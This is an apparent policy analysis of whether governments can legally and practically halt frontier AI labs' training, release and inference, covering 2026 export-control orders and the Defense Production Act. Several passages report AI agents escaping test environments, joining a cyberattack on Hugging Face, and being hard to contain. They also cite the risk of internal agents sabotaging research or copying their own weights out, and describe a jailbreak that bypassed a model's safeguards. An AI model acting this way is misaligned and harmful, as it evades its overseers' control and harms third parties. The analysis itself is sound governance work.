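# Whether governments can legally and practically halt their own frontier AI labs

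## What a government would have to stop

Frontier AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which run products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In 2026, senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly asked for outside limits on the pace of their own work, and the presidents of the United States and China agreed to coordinate on AI safety. But a government that promises another government a slowdown has to make private companies slow down. Whether it can depends on the law, on the practicalities of chips, electricity and information, and on what exactly it tries to stop.

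### From training run to release

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. People in the field call this computing power "compute" and measure it in arithmetic operations or in chips and hours.

A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially improves it. OpenAI (2023) described a pre-training stage, which gives the model its general ability to predict, reason and solve problems, and a post-training stage, which changes its behavior in more targeted ways. Much post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards when it succeeds. Inference is running a finished model to get answers or actions from it.

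Labs use their models internally for weeks or months before releasing them to the public, and sometimes never release them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) calls this internal deployment, meaning that the system is operating and producing value only inside the organization that built it. Employees often use versions that comply with any request, and a model that helps with research may be able to read the company's code and launch further training runs. OpenAI said in September 2026 that AI agents were doing part of its research, but that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems" (Fortune, 2026). A halt order would have to reach those people.

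Few companies develop frontier AI models. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a 2026 analysis by the think tank Center for American Progress, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop frontier models in the United States, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Britain's frontier lab is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to Google. A British order would bind the staff in London but would have much less power over the American parent and its computers.

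The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

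### Four kinds of halt

A government could try to stop labs from releasing, running or training models, or it could stop construction of the data centers that house the chips. If any one of these activities stops, most of the others can continue.

A release halt keeps a company from offering a model to users. It is the easiest kind of halt to check from outside, and the United States imposed one on two Anthropic models in June 2026. But the company can still train models and use them in-house, and by late 2026 the strongest models were in-house. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had become difficult,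 if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were arguing over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, but there is also public evidence of the gap, because an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

A release halt would not affect any of those models. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. The evaluation group METR had made the same point in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), arguing that an AI agent in internal use could sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company, and that a test just before release comes too late to catch this. A release halt might even speed up development for a while. By Epoch AI's reading of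 reported figures, OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between research and serving its products. A company that could not sell its newest model might therefore move some of the idle chips to research, at least until the lost revenue began to hurt.

An inference halt stops models from running for customers, staff or both. OpenAI has imposed a partial one on itself. In July 2026 thousands of its agents broke out of a test environment, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After another escape on September 20, it went further. "All inference for our most capable models remains stopped," one of its safety leads wrote,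 as quoted in Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). A complete inference halt would also stop reinforcement learning, which is part of training and consists largely of running a model and scoring what it does. Pre-training could continue.

A training halt stops development itself, including that of models no outsider has seen. OpenAI's first pause, over the summer, shows what such a halt leaves running. The company suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did work on customer-facing products, Fortune (2026) reported. About two weeks after announcing the pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model with major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for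 someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Stopping data center construction would take effect most slowly, because labs could no longer expand their computing capacity but would keep what they already had. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site at the time could do that many runs each month, and expected a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin to do over 225 a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so twenty such runs equal roughly four runs of 10^26 operations.

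### Authority, capacity and will

Whether governments can stop their labs is really three questions, about legal authority, practical capacity and political will. Legal authority is the power to give an order that the country's own law recognizes and its courts would uphold. Practical capacity is the means to detect disobedience and enforce the order. Political will is the readiness to use that authority and capacity.

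New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives the state authority but little capacity to check compliance. Developers must register with the state and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Kwon and Casper point out that registration identifies the developers but provides no information about their systems, and the law includes no independent means of verification. Officials therefore cannot tell when a company withholds information they are entitled to. The law only requires reporting, but a training halt that relied on the same information would have the same weakness.

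A government can also limit a release by asking. In June 2026, OpenAI limited the launch of its model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a broad launch. OpenAI's launch announcement confirms the request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the administration took control of releases "without any explicit statutory authority from Congress". No formal order was necessary because OpenAI had just seen the government take Anthropic's models off the market.

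A legislator with a bill usually has the will to act but not the power. The members of Congress behind the AI Kill Switch Act wanted the government to have a power over AI systems, but introducing the bill did not give it that power.

Some governments may have the means to halt their labs but be unwilling to use them. In September 2026, President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, and within days told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Earlier that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Bessent was making a judgment about competition, not about whether American law allows a pause or whether officials could enforce one.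 A foreign government would need to know which sense of "can't" was meant.

A rival government has a large stake in whether a state can halt its own labs. Axios reported that Bessent ruled out a pause because, if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". A state that thinks this way will stop only if its rival stops too, and it can rely on the rival's promise only as far as the rival can control its firms. If Beijing expects an American court to strike down a halt, or expects American labs to keep training in secret, it will discount even a sincere promise from Washington. Washington has the same problem with promises from Beijing. The labs' own proposals face this problem too. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, called in *An Alien Mind* for "widely mandated safety bars for continued development" and for international coordination. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in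 Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that OpenAI had earlier proposed an international organization that could make a coordinated slowdown possible. Such a body would have to act largely through its member states, so it would depend on how much control each has over its own companies.

Even a real pause is hard to follow from abroad. OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, according to the dates in Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced the restart on October 23. A rival relying on public statements would have believed for three weeks that training was still stopped.

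### The test order

American export licensing and Chinese party discipline are hard to compare unless the demand on them stays the same. The demand used for that purpose here is an imaginary one, the test order:

> Within 72 hours, every developer in the country stops all training runs above 10^26 operations, secret and internal ones included, for six months.

This test is a way to assess a government's powers, and nobody has proposed it as a policy. A government might want something milder or much harsher, and a power that fails the test could still be useful for other things.

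The 72-hour deadline rules out any power that needs new legislation, a long notice period or months of hearings. It is demanding for a government but probably not for a lab. OpenAI's second pause began on September 20, the day of the escape, if one counts back 11 days from October 1. A government would also have to find out what the lab was running, which OpenAI already knew.

SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or reinforcement learning. The test order uses the same count so that a lab can't avoid the threshold by splitting one large run into several small ones. The first model over the threshold was probably xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch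 AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in the conservative case and 80 in the aggressive one. Companies often don't disclose exact figures, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), so officials would have to trust a lab's own number or estimate it from the hardware.

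Compute is also only a rough measure of what a model can do. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Experiments below the compute threshold could lawfully continue throughout the six-month halt, and a lab might develop better methods and start a stronger training run as soon as the halt ended.

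The threshold may also affect countries unevenly. Epoch AI estimated that training ByteDance's Doubao-pro, an earlier Chinese model, took about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold. If Chinese runs are still that much smaller, an order that stopped most frontier training in America might leave much of China's untouched.

**Secret and internal runs.** If the order didn't explicitly cover these runs, a lab could comply by announcing nothing. Epoch AI's projection covers only models that become publicly known. SB 53 requires large developers to send California regular summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models, but these summaries are not lists of training runs. This part of the order depends most on government capacity.

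A **six-month** halt would be far longer than OpenAI's voluntary pauses, which lasted two weeks and 11 days. It would give a company time to sue and get a first ruling, and the cost of idle chips would become a serious grievance. The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so the computing power sold each quarter would be nearly 60% greater by the end of the halt than at the start. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, trail the best closed models in cyber capabilities by six to seven months, and the top open-weight model is Chinese. An American halt that China did not match could use up nearly all of that lead.

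## Export controls and the eighteen-day shutdown of June 2026

The United States has once, in June 2026, ordered restrictions that took a frontier AI lab's models off the market. It used export law, which is meant to control what leaves the country. No administration had enforced that law against access to an AI model before.

### How an export license requirement works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations apply when a company exports a covered item, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. They may require a license for this, either because the item is on BIS's control list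 or because of who will receive it and what they will do with it. A company that goes ahead without a required license risks civil and criminal penalties.

Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's country. The regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the rule covers a release to a Chinese engineer on a work visa but not to one with a green card.

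BIS often makes rules by publishing a draft and inviting comments, which is slow. It can skip this by sending an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for a given export, effective immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China, and often follows them with a public rule.

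Until 2026, nearly all export controls on AI concerned chips. The Biden administration added model weights to the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

### From a voluntary framework to a shutdown

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in response to Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly set the period at up to 90 days. The White House pulled that draft on May 21 after Trump worried that it would hold American labs back in competition with Chinese ones, according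 to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Arnold & Porter noted two days after the signing that the order does not specify what would happen to a company that declined to take part.

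On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Bessent and that the Commerce order came at the end of a 24-hour scramble.

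The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The restrictions applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, set no end date and did not explain why the restrictions were needed.

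Americans could legally go on using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone that night and left its older ones running. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many requests come from other companies' software and autonomous agents rather than from a person who logs in, and any of them may originate with a foreign employee of an American customer.

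The shutdown was therefore worldwide because Anthropic's systems did not identify users' nationality, which the company or its rivals could fix. A lab with that information could obey the same letter and keep serving Americans. If Commerce tries this again in a few years, it may achieve much less than a release halt.

The government and Anthropic still disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's version, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. By his account, a trusted partner demonstrated the jailbreak, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

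Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. At the end of the month, the company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Anthropic's own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

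If those tests are right, the ban took almost nothing away from attackers. But an interested party ran them, and the government has not offered a detailed reply. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's testing office, for that evaluation. Anthropic says researchers from the same office tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That view is hard to reconcile with an emergency unless the researchers reached it only after the letter went out.

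Anthropic's engineers met Commerce Department officials on June 15, and talks continued daily. On June 26 Lutnick sent another letter letting a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes him citing "significant progress". On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1.

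By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but refused more harmless coding requests. It had also accepted terms that went well beyond one jailbreak. According to the law firm Steptoe, the company promised to search its own models for security flaws, tell officials about malicious use and plan later releases with them. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

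### Whether the letter was lawful

Lutnick cited section 744.22 of the regulations, which deals with military intelligence, and 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the part of the 2018 act that deals with emerging technologies. The whole letter is legally valid only if a model is an item that export law covers, answering a prompt counts as transferring the model, and the two provisions support a license requirement for every foreigner in the world.

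**Is a model "technology"?** The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Rozenshtein calls model weights "the cleanest fit" for export law, but Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention weights. The letter also did not identify any item whose development or use required Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology.

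To address that gap, Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answer might itself be technology if it contained information necessary to build software that export law already covers, such as software for cyberattacks. This could justify a control on certain dangerous answers, but it doesn't obviously justify one on help with a tax return, and the letter made no distinction between the two.

Anthropic had a possible defense, because the regulations exempt software that a company has already disseminated widely. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this a plausible way out. But the defense is hard to reconcile with the main objection to the letter, which is that users never receive the model, since that would mean Anthropic has not disseminated it.

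The weakest step is treating the answer to a prompt as a "release." A Fable 5 user sends text to a server and gets text back, without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, and Mayer Brown found all three still on the BIS website at the end of June. In January 2026, the House of Representatives also passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export law to remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if BIS already had that power.

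Commerce's best reply is probably distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained that DeepSeek and other foreign labs do this. So access does reveal something of the model, if slowly. Harvard Law Review answers that engineers can also laboriously reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, yet the regulations expressly leave object code out of the deemed-export rule. A court might find distillation more serious, since the rival ends up with a working competitor, but it would still have to read "release" more broadly than BIS did before June.

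**Does section 744.22 reach every foreigner?** The section lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to all foreign persons, so a Canadian paralegal needed a license just as a Russian intelligence officer did. The obvious defense of applying it so broadly is that the officer could pose as the paralegal, and if Anthropic can't tell them apart, only a ban on both keeps the officer out.

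Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground. The impostor argument also does not explain the ban on Anthropic's foreign employees, since the company knows who they are. Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

Section 4817 permits interim controls of this kind on emerging technologies essential to national security, and doesn't limit them to listed countries. But it also provides for an interagency process and public notice before the government identifies such a technology. On June 18, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process, in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

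Kessler gave a partial answer at the July hearing. He said there had been no interagency review and the law required none. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but BIS does not need their formal sign-off to send an is-informed letter. He may well be right about is-informed letters in general, but Commerce also needs to show that BIS can use one to impose a control under section 4817. The June letter combined the speed of section 744.22 with the breadth of section 4817. Section 744.22 allows a fast private letter but applies to a short list of countries, while section 4817 could cover the world but comes with a slower procedure.

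Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work on national security at the Justice Department, and the Harvard Law Review essay largely agree about the letter. Both think BIS can probably control weights but doubt that it can control access. Rozenshtein called the authority "plausible" on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the text, but he was comparing it with the Pentagon's attempt to brand Anthropic a supply chain risk, which he thought legally dubious. He also found it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export. The Harvard Law Review essay, written with access to the text, judged the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Customers were never offered the weights, so the shutdown rested on the order's restriction of access, which had the weakest legal support.

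No court is known to have ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23 to have the order vacated. Legion argues that the order exceeds every statute it could rest on, and invokes the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorize executive action of great economic and political importance. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which removed most of the case's urgency and may have made it moot. Anthropic had far more at stake than Legion, but it complied and negotiated. The Remote Access Security Act, which would fix the weakest step in the legal basis for a future order, was still pending in Congress on June 30.

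### GPT-5.6 and the argument over "de facto licensing"

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the request of the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices, without receiving any letter. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. About 20 companies got a preview on June 26. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

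OpenAI's public wording was milder. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the partners as companies "whose participation has been shared with the government" and says the process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. It says no single step created this system, but officials now decide what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it, so outsiders can't check what the companies have agreed to.

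Kessler came close to conceding the point in July, when a congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward. He replied that any company that strays from the executive order's path is now aware of the bureau's "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global.

There is a reasonable case that this was not a licensing system. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI describes its decision as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. The June letter did not formally contradict the executive order, because the order's disclaimer covers only its section on frontier models and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers. A licensing system normally has a published standard, an application form and a penalty for operating without a license, and OpenAI faced none of these. In June the government reportedly had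 no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Acting against one company but not its equals is case-by-case pressure rather than licensing, though it may be worse.

"De facto" still seems fair for the release of the very strongest models, because both companies that launched one in June ended up waiting for officials to approve it. Foreign governments should notice how fragile this arrangement is. It works only as long as labs expect that refusing a request will bring a letter, and that courts will leave the letter in force long enough to hurt them. A licensing statute would bind even a lab that had stopped fearing the administration.

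### Could export law stop a training run?

Export law easily meets the test order's 72-hour deadline, since Anthropic shut down two models within hours of receiving the letter. On paper, it can also cover the order's six-month duration, because the June license requirement ran until further notice.

Covering every developer is harder because BIS would have to write to each company. It could do this for the handful of known American labs, but not for a lab that officials have never heard of. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be the natural agency to help, but Rasser writes that it has roughly 30 staff. It has run more than 40 evaluations and has testing agreements with five big developers. Those agreements let it examine models before deployment but do not give it an inventory of what each lab is training.

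The more basic problem is that export controls apply to transfers, and training is not a transfer. When a company in California trains a model in a Texas data center with American staff, nothing goes abroad and no foreign person receives anything, so there is no export to license. Lutnick's letter did not require Anthropic to stop training, and it did not even bar the company's American employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

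Commerce could try to restrict training by limiting which employees can work on it. For example, it could send every lab a letter barring foreign persons from the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This would have a stronger legal basis than the June letter did, because an employee who works directly with weights probably does receive technology. A lab might answer that weights are more like object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out people a lab needs to fix the flaws that alarm officials, and that over time it would make foreign talent very hard to recruit.

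It would surely slow some runs. How much would depend on how many of the people keeping a run going are on visas, and how fast the lab could hand their work to citizens and permanent residents. But the chips could keep computing. Google DeepMind would probably be hit hardest, since sending weights from an American data center to its London headquarters is clearly an export. For the same reason, a lab could not escape an American halt by copying a half-trained model to a data center abroad without a license. That restriction would help a government that had some other way of stopping runs at home.

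Commerce could also seek a pause in training indirectly, by bargaining. It lifted the June controls after Anthropic made promises about future launches, and it could similarly offer to let a lab keep serving foreign customers in exchange for a six-month pause in training. Refusing would be expensive for a company that sells worldwide and can't sort its users by nationality. The company could still refuse and challenge the idea that answering a prompt is an export, or it could accept and continue a run that officials didn't know about. The threat wouldn't work on a developer with no customers yet, because it would have no sales to lose.

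## The Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers

The Defense Production Act covers what companies do within the United States, whereas export law depends on a transfer to a foreigner. Congress passed the Act in 1950 so that President Truman could direct American industry during the Korean War.

### What remains of the 1950 law

The Act began with seven titles and has three left, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The title that let the government requisition private property lapsed in 1953, so a president can't use the Act to take over a data center. A president who tried to do so without a statute would face the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling against Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

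Title I contains the Act's powers to compel companies. Under the priorities power, the president can make a company accept a government contract and fill it ahead of its other orders. Agencies use this power routinely. Under the allocation power, the president can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. Six agencies exercise these powers for him. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also handles export licenses, administers the main set of regulations.

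Title III lets the government fund companies to expand production it considers essential to defense. It does not provide for paying a company to produce less. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes how the Energy Department used it in October 2026 to put $42 million into a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $50 million into power lines in Virginia and West Virginia. The Pentagon has also used Title III to buy $400 million of stock in the rare-earth miner MP Materials, which put the Pentagon on course to become the largest shareholder, but the same sum would buy a negligible share of OpenAI or Anthropic.

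Two of the supporting powers in Title VII matter for a halt. Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies by regulation or subpoena. Section 708 lets him approve voluntary agreements among competitors and gives the participants a defense against antitrust suits. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey by the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that labs could use section 708 to agree on a pause or on a pace for increasing the size of training runs. This could help labs that say they want to slow down together, since rivals who agree to stop developing a product would otherwise risk prosecution. But an agreement can't bind a lab that declines to join. The process is also slow, because the Federal Emergency Management Agency's 2020 agreement with medical suppliers took from May to August.

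### Moving computing power away from training

A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. If the government can direct those chips to other work, it can stop the run without claiming a power to regulate AI. LawAI sketches two ways to do this. BIS could allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet its licensing conditions, or it could order companies that don't meet those conditions to put other work ahead of dangerous frontier models.

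The regulations give this argument some support. They allow a kind of allocation order called a directive, which can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or to divert facilities from one purpose to another. A directive telling every owner of a large AI cluster not to use it for runs above 10^26 operations would look much like the test order. The Act also shields companies from damages for obeying, so a cloud provider that cut off a lab to comply would not owe the lab compensation for breach of contract.

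The Act's "national defense" requirement is also fairly easy to meet. Congress has widened the definition repeatedly, and it now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. LawAI cites guidance from the Act's interagency committee that Title I can be used against cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism. An administration worried about a model that can break into power grids could easily tie that concern to cyberattacks or critical infrastructure.

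The government has used Title I to forbid something before. In April 2020, FEMA relied on the title's allocation power to bar exports of masks and surgical gloves without the agency's approval. LawAI writes that the government has not used this power since the end of the Cold War, but *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also counts the pandemic among its uses.

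FEMA, though, stopped exports so that American hospitals would have more masks. A training halt would keep chips from one use without necessarily supplying them to another, which raises a problem under the Act's limit on controlling the civilian market. The president may not use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in that market unless he finds both that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs for it cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting normal civilian distribution (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026).

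Advanced chips are probably scarce and critical. The second required finding, that defense needs for the chips cannot otherwise be met, is much harder to make, because a government that orders the chips to sit idle would have no unmet defense need for them.

Government lawyers could argue that the limit does not apply when a lab rents computing from Microsoft. The limit covers "material," while the allocation power also covers services and facilities, and the lab is buying a service. But the Act defines materials to include services ancillary to their use, which could well describe renting out chips. The lawyers might do better to argue that an order to one lab does not control "general distribution." That argument would be reasonable for a single company but weakest for the test order, which applies to every developer in the country.

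A president could also use the chips for work the government actually needs. After the summer's cyber incidents, it might want enormous computing power to look for flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power plants. Such an order would be much closer to what Congress had in mind in 1950. Paying for the work through priority contracts would be very expensive, however. The five labs in Epoch AI's estimates used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, six months of that capacity would cost about $53 billion, roughly four times what Congress has appropriated for the Act since fiscal 2020. Because the same chips serve the labs' customers, buying all of that capacity would take ChatGPT and Claude offline as well as stop the training runs.

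A court would therefore probably uphold an order that moved a specific block of computing to a specific defense task, but probably not one that told the whole industry to stop. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whose work Rozenshtein draws on, describes the allocation language as the sort that executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation. Its broad wording helps the government, but judges are wary of finding a vast power in a clause that hardly anyone has used.

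The 72-hour deadline is less of a problem. A directive can take effect at once, and disobeying it is a crime under the Act. The penalties are small, at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. A frontier lab could easily pay the fine, but an executive would take the prison term seriously. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer whom Rozenshtein quotes on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, expected that a company facing a formal order would comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. Such an order can come within days, so a halt under Title I might begin on time and end the following week.

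### Biden's reporting rule and Hegseth's ultimatum

The government has invoked the Act against AI companies twice, once to collect information and once as a threat. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, the most capable models. The companies had to report their training runs, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. Until Commerce chose another threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the test order.

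The reporting rule rested on section 705. LawAI found that BIS had previously used that section mostly for one-off surveys of particular industries and had last surveyed AI in 1994. Biden's order instead demanded reports on an "ongoing basis." Republicans and some industry groups objected that the Act concerns production, not restriction. LawAI called that objection legally dubious but thought the peacetime use of section 705 was aggressive by historical standards. No one had tested that use in court by the time President Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

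Section 705 matters for a halt because it could uncover secret and internal runs, which no other power in the Act does, nor does the June export letter. A president could revive the rule with a new executive order and send subpoenas to the known labs and cloud companies the same day. Getting useful answers within 72 hours would be harder. Biden signed his order on October 30, 2023, and three months later Commerce announced that it was collecting reports. The government would also need the information before the halt began, so if it had let the reporting lapse, it would begin the halt with little idea of who was training what.

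On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Hegseth wanted it to allow any lawful use.

Rozenshtein, writing the next day, thought Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, and that its reach depended on what he demanded. If the Pentagon wanted the existing model without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that it was buying the same product on different terms, and the allocation language about "conditions" slightly supported that argument. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, that looked like a new product. The Act does not clearly authorize the government to force a company to create one,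 and Commerce's regulations let companies refuse orders for items they don't supply, unless Commerce directs otherwise.

Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon tried to label it a supply chain risk instead of issuing an order under the Act. As a result, no court decided how much authority Title I gives the government over a lab. The episode is also poor evidence for a power to halt, because Hegseth was trying to get more use out of a model. An order to stop training would not require a lab to supply any product, old or new, so it could not rest on the priorities power and would need the less tested allocation power.

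The two episodes also make it hard for Washington to claim that the Act has nothing to do with AI, because officials under presidents of both parties have taken the position that it applies to frontier labs. A foreign government could fairly ask why the Act could compel Anthropic to serve the Pentagon but not to pause. The legal answer is that the Act is far better suited to obtaining goods than to stopping work, but Beijing may suspect that this is an excuse.

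### An expiry date of December 11

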